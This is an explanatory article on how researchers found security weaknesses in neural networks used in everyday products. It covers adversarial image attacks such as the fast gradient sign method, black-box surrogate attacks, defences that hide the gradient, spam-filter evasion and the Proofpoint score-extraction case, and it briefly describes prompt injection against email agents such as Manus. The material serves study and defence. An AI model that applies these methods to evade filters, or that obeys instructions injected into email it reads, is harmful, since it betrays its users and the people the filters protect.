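# Security weaknesses of neural networks in everyday products, and how they were found

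## Where neural networks are used and what counts as a weakness

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers, called weights, rather than from rules written by a programmer. A training procedure fits the weights to example data. Mail services use neural networks to sort spam, phone makers use them to recognise an owner's face, and carmakers use them to read road signs. Companies such as OpenAI sell assistants that use them to write text and, increasingly, to act in a person's email or bank account. Each of these uses gives somebody a reason to make the program fail, such as a spammer trying to reach an inbox or a thief trying to unlock a phone. Security researchers looked for ways to do this and found them in mail filters, cars, phones, cameras, smart speakers and chatbots.

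### From numbers to an answer

A neural network handles only numbers, so the product first has to convert its input to numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A sentence becomes a series of numbers that each stand for a word or piece of a word.

The smallest part of a network, a unit, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple curve. Suppose a mail filter has one unit with three inputs: the number of links in a message (weight 1.2), the number of times the word "free" appears (weight 0.8), and the number of times the recipient has written to the sender before (weight −1.5). The unit also adds a constant, −1.0. For a stranger's message with two links and one "free", the sum is 1.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 − 1.0 = 2.2. The curve, 1/(1 + e^−z) for a sum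 z, converts any sum to a number between 0 and 1. It converts 2.2 to 0.90, which the filter treats as a 90% chance of spam. Real networks arrange many such units in layers, with each layer feeding the next, and have from thousands to many billions of weights. The people who build a network don't choose what the numbers in its middle layers stand for, and often no one knows what they represent.

To set the weights, engineers start from random values and train the network on examples with known answers. Suppose the message above was in fact wanted mail. A common measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer, here −ln(0.10), or about 2.3. The training program computes a gradient, which is how the error changes when each weight changes slightly. Here, the gradient for a weight is the score minus the correct answer (0.90 − 0), times the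 input that the weight multiplies. This gives 1.8 for the links, 0.9 for "free", and 0 for past correspondence, since there was none. The gradient for the constant is 0.9. The program moves each weight and the constant a small step against its gradient. With a step size of 0.1, the weight on links falls from 1.2 to 1.02, the weight on "free" from 0.8 to 0.71, and the constant from −1.0 to −1.09. The same message now scores 0.84, and the error falls to 1.8. Training repeats this over a great many examples.

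The gradient matters for security because the same calculation, with the weights held fixed, shows how the error changes when each *input* changes slightly. If the message really was spam, deleting one link would cut its score from 0.90 to 0.73, and one earlier message from the recipient would instead cut it to 0.67. A spammer who knows the effect of each input can tell which ones to change. For the photograph, the calculation gives 150,528 values, one for each input.

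A filter or a face recogniser stops once it has a score, but a chatbot uses scores to build an answer piece by piece. Its network scores every possible next piece of text, then the program picks one of the likely ones, adds it to the text so far and runs the network again. A long answer takes thousands of these rounds.

Training a neural network takes far more computing than running it, so app makers usually train on servers and then deploy the finished network. *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways to deploy it. The maker can put the network inside the app, which keeps the user's data on the phone and works without a connection, or keep it on a server and have the phone send data there. This choice largely determines whether an attacker can get a copy of the network.

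### How many products contain one

In September 2018, Xu and colleagues searched the installation files of 16,500 popular free Android apps for traces of neural-network software. They found them in only 211 apps, or 1.3%, but those apps accounted for 11.9% of all downloads in the sample. In 81% of the 211, the network supported a core function. The most common use was retouching photographs.

Almeida, Laskaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Smart at what cost?*, repeated the exercise with two snapshots of the Google Play store, from February 2020 and April 2021. The number of apps with neural networks rose from 236 to 377, or 2.3% of the 16,653 apps in the later snapshot, and the number of network files rose from 821 to 1,666. More than 89% of the files processed images. Many detected objects or faces, and finance apps used them to read identity cards. Only 318 of the 1,666 files were distinct,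 as developers had mostly used ready-made networks, sometimes retraining the last few layers.

These figures are now out of date, and they were probably low even then, since both teams looked only at free apps and largely searched for traces of known software libraries. The figures for 2026 are a looser measure. Sensor Tower (2026), a company that sells data on the app market, projected 10 billion downloads in the first half of the year for apps with "AI" in their descriptions. That count reflects advertising as much as technology, because an app advertised as using AI can do all the work on a server, and a camera app can contain three networks that its description doesn't mention.

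Assistants are easier to count, although the counts come from interested parties and use different units. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026, according to *Are AI's Consumer Applications Hitting a Wall?* (Kantrowitz, 2026). Sensor Tower estimated that the ChatGPT mobile app had one billion monthly users in May. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users for September, a third more than in February. Between February and September, Kantrowitz argued that consumer use was levelling off, citing third-party data that showed flat daily use across chatbots as a group. Weekly use of ChatGPT can grow while daily chatbot use stays flat, because people who open ChatGPT once a week add little to the daily total.

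The best evidence on home use comes from the Pew Research Center, which has no commercial interest in the products. Pew questioned 5,119 US adults in February for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). In that survey, 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and 24% used them daily. Some 35% had a smart speaker, 18% had a doorbell with AI features, and 13% had a robot vacuum cleaner with AI features. Six in ten read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so many people read a network's output without ever opening a chatbot.

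Many car brands sell vehicles with a windscreen camera that reads road signs, and neural networks increasingly do this reading. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, checked the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States in 2023 and found direct evidence of such a camera for at least 13 of them. Those 13 brands sold about 10.7 million vehicles that year, but the evidence is by brand and doesn't show how many of those vehicles had the feature.

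The newest development is the agent, an assistant that carries out tasks on its own, such as answering mail or buying a train ticket. Survey estimates of how many people use agents vary widely. *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 8% of US adults use them, based on a survey of 7,675 people by Channel V Media, a public relations agency. SEON, which sells fraud prevention, surveyed 2,026 US adults in October 2026 and found that 68% used an agent at least weekly (The Paypers, *SEON survey on consumer trust in AI agents*). Use cannot have changed that much in a few weeks, so it is more likely that many of SEON's respondents counted any chatbot as an agent. The consulting firm EY (2026) asked more than 18,000 people in 23 countries and regions about AI that acts without human intervention, and 16% had used it in the previous six months. About one in ten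 had let an agent buy something for them.

What those agents can reach matters more here than how many there are. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* quotes a 2026 consumer report by "Menlo", evidently the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, since Menlo Ventures (2025) issued the previous year's report in the same series. According to the quotation, 36% of consumers had given an agent access to their email, 33% to their browser, 31% to their messaging apps, 29% to their cloud storage, 27% to their calendar, 23% to their health apps and 20% to their financial accounts. The quotation does not define "consumers", but if EY and Channel V Media are even roughly right about how few people use agents, these must be shares of agent users, not of the whole public. The firm also has money in the business. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report on company spending,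 appeared under a banner, signed "From your partners", that congratulated Anthropic, the maker of the Claude assistant, on its stock market listing.

SEON instead asked what people *would* share, and 34% said their calendars and 15% their financial information. The size of the group is therefore very uncertain, but there is little doubt that some people have already given access to their inboxes, and a smaller number to their bank accounts.

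### Errors, bugs and weaknesses

All neural networks make mistakes. A sign reader may miss a stop sign covered in snow, and a mail filter may discard an invoice. A mistake becomes a security weakness when someone can cause it deliberately and benefit from it. Unlike snow, an attacker can choose which sign to cover and try a better pattern after a failed attempt.

High accuracy is weak evidence that a neural network is secure, because accuracy is averaged over ordinary inputs and an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. Suppose a spam filter judges 99.9% of ordinary mail correctly. A spammer who finds one wording that the filter misjudges can send it a million times, and the filter will stop almost none of those messages.

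Whether something counts as a weakness therefore depends on who might exploit it. Security researchers describe that attacker in a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the main attacker wants a car to miss a stop sign or a 25 mph limit, knows nothing about the internals of the car's software, and can put stickers on the sign. The attack would be much easier with a copy of the car's network, and may not be possible without the stickers.

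A weakness in a network also differs from an ordinary coding bug, which can be traced to particular lines of code. A programmer may have forgotten to check the length of an incoming file, for example, so that an overlong file crashes the program or lets an attacker take it over. The flaw may get a CVE number, a public identifier for a reported security hole. The maker corrects the faulty lines and sends out an update, and that particular attack stops working on every device that installs it. When a network misreads a sign with stickers on it, there is no faulty line to correct, because the error comes from millions of weights that together give the right answer nearly everywhere else. The maker can train the network further on pictures of stickered signs. This often helps, but it changes many weights at once, may spoil answers that used to be right, and doesn't guarantee that the network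 will correctly read a sign with a new sticker. A successful defense usually lowers the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim) but seldom brings it to zero.

Real products combine flaws in ordinary code with weaknesses in the neural network itself. TechRadar described how researchers at Salt Labs got text in an email to run as program code inside Manus, an AI agent with access to the user's Gmail. They reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme, and the attack no longer works. A patch could remove that flaw, but the agent's underlying difficulty in telling its owner's instructions from text in somebody else's email does not come from a line of code that can be patched.

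### Where a flaw can sit, and what the attacker can see

Between the outside world and a product's action there are four places for a flaw.

The first place an attacker can interfere is the sensor that supplies the network's input. A bright torch pointed at a doorbell camera washes out the picture, so the network works correctly but has only a useless image to process. Wang and colleagues distinguish attacks of this sort, which include jamming cameras, radar and laser scanners or feeding them false signals, from attacks on the network itself.

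When the flaw is in the network, the network gives a wrong answer even though the sensor captured the scene accurately, as with the stickers on the stop sign. *Evasion* means altering an input so that a deployed network misjudges it, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. Attackers may also want to copy the network itself. This is called *extraction*, and they can copy all or part of the network from a device or by using its answers.

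In *poisoning*, an attacker alters training data, either before the product ships or between updates, so that the network learns something the attacker wants. For example, many mail services let users mark a message as "not spam" and may use those clicks in later training. A spammer with a few thousand accounts could use them to mark their own spam as "not spam".

The last place is the surrounding software, which decides what goes into the network and what happens with the result. An email assistant, for example, typically combines its owner's request and an incoming message into one text for the network to process. This allows *prompt injection*, in which an assistant follows instructions placed in material it reads as if its user had written them. The weakness is partly in the network, but the surrounding software determines whether an attack merely produces an inaccurate summary or causes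 the assistant to forward a password.

An attacker's methods depend heavily on access to the network. With white-box access, the attacker has the network's weights and design and can compute the gradient for any input directly. Outsiders can often get this access, because anyone who downloads a photo app with a built-in network has the file on their own phone. Of the network files that Xu and colleagues extracted in 2018, 39.2% had their contents disguised in some way and only 19.2% were encrypted. The team judged the rest trivial to extract.

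With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, like anybody typing questions to ChatGPT. The attacker can't read the gradient directly but can estimate it by sending many slightly different inputs and comparing the outputs, which takes time and may attract attention. Alternatively, the attacker can design the attack on a surrogate model, a stand-in network that the attacker owns, and rely on transfer, the tendency of an attack designed on one network to work on another. Wang and colleagues used the surrogate approach with cars, because the makers keep their sign readers closed and no general method exists for reconstructing them. If somebody extracts the weights from a closed product, everyone with a copy of those weights has white-box access.

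## Image recognition: small changes that alter the answer

An image classifier uses a picture's pixels to compute a score for each possible label, such as "digit 3" or "ostrich", and outputs the label with the highest score. Much of what researchers know about fooling neural networks comes from experiments on these classifiers, usually with public collections of pictures. MNIST has 70,000 handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, CIFAR-10 has tiny colour photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet has ordinary photographs in 1,000 classes.

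### A by-product of another question

In 2013, researchers usually worked out what a unit in a trained network represented by finding the pictures that gave it its highest output. If those pictures were all digits with a round lower stroke, the unit presumably detected round lower strokes. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) did the same with random mixtures of units and got sets of pictures that had just as much in common, so single units seemed to have no special meaning. They then examined a second common assumption, that a tiny change to a picture does not change the network's answer.

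To test it, they looked for the smallest change that would produce a wrong answer. Let x be the picture, written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, r the list of changes, and f(x) the label that the network gives. For a wrong label l, chosen in advance, the problem is:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1.

‖r‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the last condition keeps the result a valid picture. Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network, so the team minimised c‖r‖ + error(x + r, l) instead. The first term penalises large changes, and the second falls as the network's answer moves towards label l. The team searched for the value of c that gave the smallest successful change.

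The team tried the search on small digit classifiers, on a network trained on about 10 million images from YouTube, and on AlexNet, then a leading classifier of photographs. It succeeded for every picture. AlexNet labelled every photograph in one altered set "ostrich", although people could hardly tell them from the originals. The team called such pictures adversarial examples. Random noise did far less damage. In one set of digits, accuracy was still 51% with noise so strong that people could hardly read them, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

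The changes also caused some errors in other networks. Changes designed on a digit-recognition network with two layers of 200 units made a similar network with layers of 100 units misread 20.3% of the pictures, and changes designed on the smaller network made the larger one misread 6.6%. Stronger random noise caused no errors in either. One heavily restricted classifier misread 22.7% of the pictures altered for another, but it already misread 21.2% of unaltered ones, so the changes had little effect. The team also trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of MNIST. Changes designed on the first made the second misread only 5.9% of the digits. When the team enlarged the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel on average, the figure rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size.

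Security researchers had been evading simpler programs, such as early spam filters, for about a decade, and one group was already using the gradient to do it. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, first presented at a conference in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) limited how much the attacker could change an input, then altered it step by step in the direction that lowered the classifier's score for "malicious". In their demonstration, the classifier read an altered handwritten 3 as a 7, though it hardly resembled one. That classifier was a support vector machine, a simpler kind of program than a neural network, but the team also worked out the gradient for neural networks and tested the method on some that screen PDF files for malware. Following the gradient alone often stalled there, because the network's score was almost flat around many malicious files,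 so they added a term that pulled each file towards known harmless ones. They also found that an attacker without a copy of the classifier could train a stand-in on just 100 files and often do nearly as well. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) credits this work with anticipating adversarial examples in deep networks. Szegedy's team added the findings that the changes could be nearly invisible and that the best image classifiers of the day were vulnerable.

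### Why small changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues speculated that adversarial examples sit in "pockets" that are too rare to turn up among ordinary test pictures but so densely scattered that almost every picture has one next to it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered a simpler explanation, which is that a unit's weighted sum over very many inputs can change a lot even if each input changes only slightly.

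A unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ computes the sum w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Suppose an attacker can change each input by at most ε. If input i changes by ηᵢ, the sum changes by w₁η₁ + … + wₙηₙ. Each term is largest when ηᵢ is ε for a positive weight and −ε for a negative one. The best attack therefore raises the sum by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), or εmn if m is the average size of a weight. When the inputs are the pixels of an image, no pixel changes by more than ε, but the total effect grows with the number of pixels.

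For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, n is 150,528. Suppose the weights are all about 0.01 in size and ε is 0.007. The aligned changes shift the sum by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel and the typical shift is only 0.007 × 0.01 × √150,528, or about 0.03. If the unit's sum starts at −5, the curve from the mail filter example gives a probability of 0.7%. Random noise leaves it at 0.7%, while the aligned changes, which are no larger at any single pixel, raise it to 99.6%.

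A deep network is not one big sum. Goodfellow's team argued, however, that engineers choose components that behave almost linearly (in straight-line fashion) because such networks are easier to train. Let J(x) be the network's error on picture x, measured against the correct label. For small changes,

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + η₁ · ∂J/∂x₁ + … + ηₙ · ∂J/∂xₙ.

This is the same kind of sum as before, with the gradient in place of the weights, so the same reasoning gives the most damaging change:

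η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ).

The symbol ∇ₓJ stands for the gradient with respect to the inputs, and "sign" replaces each of its values with +1 or −1 (or 0 where the gradient is zero). This method, called the fast gradient sign method, needs only one gradient calculation, whereas the earlier search needed many.

The fast gradient sign method changes each pixel by a small amount, ε. With ε at 0.25, it made a network misread 89.4% of MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. With ε at 0.1, it made another network misread 87.15% of CIFAR-10 pictures. An ε of 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, was enough to make GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, misread a photograph. The digits probably needed larger changes because each has only 784 pixels across which small changes can add up.

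The linear account also offers a possible explanation for transfer. If the direction of a change matters more than the exact point it reaches, the change should also fool any network whose gradient points roughly the same way, and networks trained for the same task tend to learn similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by comparing different models' wrong answers. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misread an altered digit, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The deep network and a much less linear type of network did so 54.3% of the time. The team acknowledged that the linear account did not explain all of the shared mistakes.

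### Other explanations

Some researchers look for the cause in the data. As Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) summarise this view in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, a network trained only to reduce its error will use any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that mean nothing to people. Suppose that nearly all the cat photographs in a training set share a faint texture. The texture is a valid way to predict "cat", but an attacker can erase it without visibly changing the picture. Two networks trained on similar photographs would learn the same texture, which would also explain transfer. This view is compatible with the linear account of how small changes add up, because it describes which patterns they add up to.

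Menn's own experiment suggests that people can recognize some of these patterns. The changes from an attack on one network usually look like static. When the team averaged 2,700 sets of changes for each photograph, made with 270 networks, outlines of sharks and frogs appeared. Participants who saw only the averaged changes, without the photograph, picked the right class out of 20 in 80.7% of cases. The team then split the changes into the part inside the object's outline and the part in the background. The inside part cut the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to between 32.2% and 37.0%, depending on the attack, while the background part left it above 60%. At least some of the changes therefore alter the object's shape, which people also use to recognize it.

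Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that networks can have this weakness before they are trained on any data. They studied convolutional networks, the standard design for image recognition, which apply the same small sets of weights at every position in a picture. The networks had random weights and gave one of two answers, depending on whether the output was positive or negative. With a probability of at least 95%, a single step along the gradient was enough to flip the answer.

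The argument relies on three conditions that hold with high probability for a given picture: the output is no larger than some number a, the gradient is at least as long as some number C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C from the picture. The gradient is therefore at least 2C/3 long throughout that region. Following it for a distance of 2a/C moves the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the output changes sign. For most pictures with N inputs, this distance is about 1/√N of the picture's length (measured like ‖r‖₂), multiplied by a constant that depends on the network's design. With 150,528 inputs, 1/√N is 1/388.

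The proof requires a fixed number of layers that do not widen much, and it excludes the plain form of ReLU, a function many networks use to compute each unit's output. The bigger limitation is that the proof covers networks with random weights, while real products use trained ones. Still, the result shows that fragile patterns in the data cannot be the whole explanation for why small changes alter the answer, because random networks have not learned any patterns.

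### An attack that needs only the answers

Transfer also makes it possible to attack a network whose weights stay on a company's server. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues did this with a surrogate model trained on a service's answers. Their first target was MetaMind, a company that trained classifiers on customers' data and hosted them online. The team uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits and 36 hours later had a classifier that was 94.97% accurate. They couldn't see its design or weights, and it returned only a label for each picture.

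The researchers started with 150 other images of digits, had MetaMind label them, and trained a small network of their own, the surrogate, on those labels. They used the surrogate's gradient to shift each image slightly in the direction that most affected the surrogate's output. MetaMind labelled the shifted images too, and the researchers retrained the surrogate on the larger set. Repeating this trained the surrogate to locate where MetaMind's answer switched from one digit to another. The researchers had also tried adding images at random, but this did not improve the surrogate.

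After six rounds, the surrogate read 81.2% of digits correctly, much worse than the original. That was accurate enough for the attack, which only required that the same changes fool both networks. The team altered pictures by applying the fast gradient sign method to the surrogate, with ε at 0.3, and MetaMind misread 84.24% of them. It misread 78.72% of the pictures made with a second surrogate, whose training began with 100 digits that the team had drawn on a laptop trackpad.

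They repeated the attack on digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using 800 queries to train each surrogate. Amazon's classifier misread 96.19% of the altered digits and Google's misread 88.94%, although each had been about 92% accurate on ordinary ones. Amazon's used logistic regression rather than a deep network, which makes it similar to the one-unit mail filter, but with a separate unit for each digit. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) notes that neither company claimed to use only deep learning. The team could not find out what Google used.

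The team had trained all three classifiers on its own accounts, and a change of 0.3 is visible on a digit, even if people can still read it. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that the Google service was separate from Cloud Vision, the company's ready-made image recogniser, which is trained on Google's own data. The error rates therefore do not measure how often the companies' finished products would fail, but they do show that keeping a model's weights secret is weak protection when anybody can query it. Papernot's team informed all three companies.

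### Defences that hid the gradient

Most attacks follow a network's gradient, so many defences tried to remove it. Papernot and colleagues showed the flaw in this approach by testing defensive distillation, an earlier idea of Papernot's that makes a network's output almost flat around its training pictures. The fast gradient sign method failed when they applied it directly to the protected network. But when they applied it to an ordinary surrogate, the resulting pictures fooled the protected network, because the defence had made its weak directions harder to find without removing them.

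In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were said to withstand an attacker with white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the network. Seven relied on a missing or misleading gradient, and the researchers broke six of these completely and the seventh partly.

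Some of the seven defences put a step in front of the network that has no usable gradient. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. The attackers used the real step to get the network's answer and a smooth approximation of it to calculate the gradient. Each gradient calculated this way is slightly wrong, but following them over many small changes to the image still leads to an adversarial example.

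Another defence resized each picture by a random amount and padded it with a random border, so that a change designed for one version would fail on the next. Its designers considered an attack that worked across many versions computationally impossible. Athalye's team averaged the gradient over many random versions and found changes that worked on nearly all of them. A third group of defences passed the picture through a long calculation meant to clean it, which made the gradient shrink to nothing or grow out of control as it was traced back through the calculation. The smooth approximation worked against these defences too.

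| Defence | Pictures | Accuracy under its designers' attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Compressing or rebuilding the picture | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Cleaning with a second network (PixelDefend) | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The designers had mostly tested their defences against existing attacks or weak adaptations of them, whereas a real attacker would study the defence first. Athalye's team listed five warning signs of a hidden gradient, such as a black-box attack that does better than a white-box one, and cautioned that the list might not cover every case. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues wrote that other researchers had nevertheless begun to treat the list as a conclusive test.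 They argued that a defence can pass all five checks and still seem strong because its gradient is hidden.

### Training on the attack

The two defences in the study that did not hide the gradient were both forms of adversarial training, in which the network trains on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues had tried this in 2014. At each step they made new adversarial examples for the current weights, and they weighted errors on ordinary and altered digits equally. The network's error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. The adversarially trained network still had an average confidence of 81.4% in its remaining mistakes, and the test used the same one-step attack as the training.

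A version that Madry and colleagues published in 2018 trains against a stronger attack. It looks for weights that minimise the average, over the training pictures, of

max error(x + δ), with every value of δ between −ε and ε.

In adversarial training, the program alters each picture in many small gradient steps that raise the error, keeping the changes within a permitted range. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the worst altered picture that it found. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.031 per pixel, a network trained this way still classified 47% of pictures correctly under attack, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove its designers' claims. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training reduced accuracy to 30% under the new attack.

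Defences have improved since then, but attacks still often succeed, and defended networks make more mistakes on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking that tests defended classifiers with a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. The most robust CIFAR-10 network gets 75.28% of pictures right under attack, with the same limit of about 0.031 per pixel. On unaltered pictures it gets 93.6% right, while the best undefended network gets 99.5%, so it makes about 13 times as many mistakes. On average, defended networks were less accurate on unaltered pictures than undefended networks of the same or a similar design, by 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. On ImageNet, the defended networks averaged only 46.7% accuracy under attack, even though the limit per pixel was half as large.

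The networks in the ranking date from 2018 to 2024, so newer methods may do better. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes one, an addition to adversarial training that raised one CIFAR-10 network's combined score under several attacks by 4.99%, again with a modest loss of ordinary accuracy. Scores also depend on the attacks used to test the network. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), AutoAttack became standard after its designers re-tested more than 50 defended networks and found that, in most cases, the published accuracy under attack was more than 10 percentage points too high.

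The scores also measure resistance only to slight changes in a digital picture. Athalye and colleagues noted that training against small changes to every pixel gives only limited protection against other kinds of change. An attacker with a printed sticker, for example, can change a few pixels as much as they like.

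## Spam and antivirus filters

Spammers were altering messages to get past machine-learning filters long before researchers altered photographs to fool image classifiers. The spammers' changes didn't need to be invisible, since an advertisement can still work with some odd words underneath it.

Most spam filters of the early 2000s used naive Bayes, not neural networks. Naive Bayes counts how often each word occurs in spam and in wanted mail. *The Spam-Filtering Accuracy Plateau at 99.9% Accuracy* (Yerazunis, 2004) described such filters as the standard and said that most had stopped improving at that level. The filters kept learning from new mail, and *Is your spam filter really adaptive?* (Zdziarski, 2008) recalled that most people in the field, Zdziarski included, had expected them to keep up with spammers unaided. Instead, developers and spammers had ended up repeatedly countering each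 other's changes.

### How innocent words outweigh guilty ones

A naive Bayes filter scores each word as the natural logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in wanted mail. It adds the scores of the words in a message to a starting value for how common spam is overall. The total is the logarithm of the odds that the message is spam.

Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the starting value is ln 1 = 0. If "free" appears in 20% of spam and 2% of wanted mail, it scores ln 10 = 2.30. If "pills" appears in 5% of spam and 0.1% of wanted mail, it scores ln 50 = 3.91. A message with both words totals 6.21, or odds of 500 to 1 that it is spam. Losing a wanted message is worse than letting spam through, so suppose the filter blocks only at odds above 5.5 to 1, a total of 1.70. This message is well above that threshold, so the filter blocks it.

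The spammer now adds three words that are more common in wanted mail: "meeting" (in 1% of spam and 8% of wanted mail, scoring −2.08), "Thursday" (1% and 6%, scoring −1.79) and "attached" (2% and 10%, scoring −1.61). The total falls to 0.73, and the message gets through with its sales pitch unchanged. (A full calculation would also include small scores for words that the message lacks.) The total is the same kind of weighted sum as in the attacks on images, but the spammer makes a few large changes instead of 150,528 tiny ones.

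### A filter trained to beat a filter

A spammer usually can't see a filter's word scores. John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the mail filter POPFile, described a way around this at the 2004 MIT Spam Conference. Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004) quotes a BBC article on the experiment. He sent himself the same message 10,000 times, adding a fixed number of random words each time. When a copy got through, he used it to train a second, "evil" filter, which helped him find the best words to add. The second filter was an early surrogate model, like the one Papernot's team trained on MetaMind's labels twelve years later.

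The words that worked were personal, however. In the Python mailing list thread *spam classification breaker*, one contributor found it strange that words like "Berkshire" and "Marriott" helped a message get through. Another guessed that Graham-Cumming had been to a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu judged that the method was too much work for a single target but might be useful against a large group sharing one filter. A real spammer would also need to learn which copies had arrived, for example by including a remote image that loads when somebody opens the message.

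Wittel and Wu tested an easier attack that needs no such feedback. They took one short spam and added random words to it, making 1,000 versions for each number of words added. With 100 words from a list of common English words, the SpamBayes filter passed 943 versions as wanted mail and marked the other 57 as unsure. With 100 words from a dictionary, it passed none and marked 978 as unsure. After training on the original spam, SpamBayes still passed 735 of the versions with 100 common words.

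### Filtering as a game

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated filtering as a game in which each side has gains and losses. In their simplest version, the spammer gains 20 points when a spam gets through and loses one point per added word, so it is worth adding up to 20 words. The filter gains one point for a correct answer, loses one for passing a spam and loses at least ten for blocking wanted mail. With a loss of ten, blocking is the better choice when the odds of spam exceed (1 + 10)/(1 + 1), the 5.5 in the example above.

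The spammer's best move is to make the cheapest set of changes that lowers the message's total to the threshold. In the example, the total must fall by 6.21 − 1.70 = 4.51. If all words cost the same, the spammer starts by adding the ones that lower the total most. If even the cheapest set costs more than the reward, the spammer leaves the message unchanged.

A filter that expects spammers to alter their messages can work out which original spam messages a spammer would have turned into the one it received. It adds up the probabilities of those originals and uses the total in place of the probability that a spammer would have written the received message as it stands.

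Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. Without an attack, the ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages.

| What the spammer may do | Spams missed by the ordinary filter | Spams missed by the filter that expects the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add up to 200 characters of words | 477 | 94 |
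| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The new filter also blocked fewer wanted messages, at most one compared with two. Its design was based on the assumption that real spammers disguise their mail, so it could let through messages that looked like undisguised spam. A spammer who didn't disguise their mail might therefore get through.

When the team repeated the game over many rounds, with spammers adding words to their messages, the spammers and the filter never reached a stable state. Once spammers had overused a word, retraining stopped the filter from counting it as innocent. The spammers then dropped the word, the next retraining made the filter count it as innocent again, and the spammers went back to using it.

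The calculation assumes that the spammer knows every score in the filter. Lowd and Meek called this assumption unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*, but they also gave efficient methods for learning enough about a linear filter to attack it, and showed that the methods worked on real spam data.

These filters all add up separate scores, and there was some reason to hope that more complex models would resist such attacks. In naive Bayes, the word "meeting" subtracts 2.08 from the total of any message. A filter that looks at several words together can learn that "meeting" means little in a message about pills. Yerazunis found that a filter based on word sequences was considerably more accurate than naive Bayes. Wittel and Wu also tried their attack on CRM114, a filter that uses word sequences, and it caught every version of their message. But all the versions came from a single spam message,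 and nobody had yet designed an attack for CRM114.

### Scores left in the message headers

Proofpoint sells organisations a mail filter called Email Protection. In 2019 the filter wrote its spam scores into each message's headers, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide. Customers used the scores to check the filter's work. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains how outsiders could see them too. If a customer's system accepted mail for an address that didn't exist, another mail server further along could return the message to its sender with the scores still in the headers.

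Security researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers collected messages with their Proofpoint scores and presented the results at the DerbyCon conference in 2019. Their public code, *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019), trains a copy of the scoring system. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* describes the steps. The researchers chose a score in the message headers that usually ran from 1 to 999, with higher numbers for safer mail, and trained a small neural network to predict it from the words in a message, ignoring their order. They could then test as many words as they liked on their own computer, without Proofpoint seeing the tests, and learn which ones raised or lowered the score. Finally, they used those words to write malicious emails that got better scores from the real filter.

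Graham-Cumming had learned only whether each message got through. A score from 1 to 999 is much more informative because it shows how far a message is from the threshold and whether a change has helped. The copy was a neural network, but the public accounts don't identify the type of model Proofpoint used, and the attack didn't depend on the type of model.

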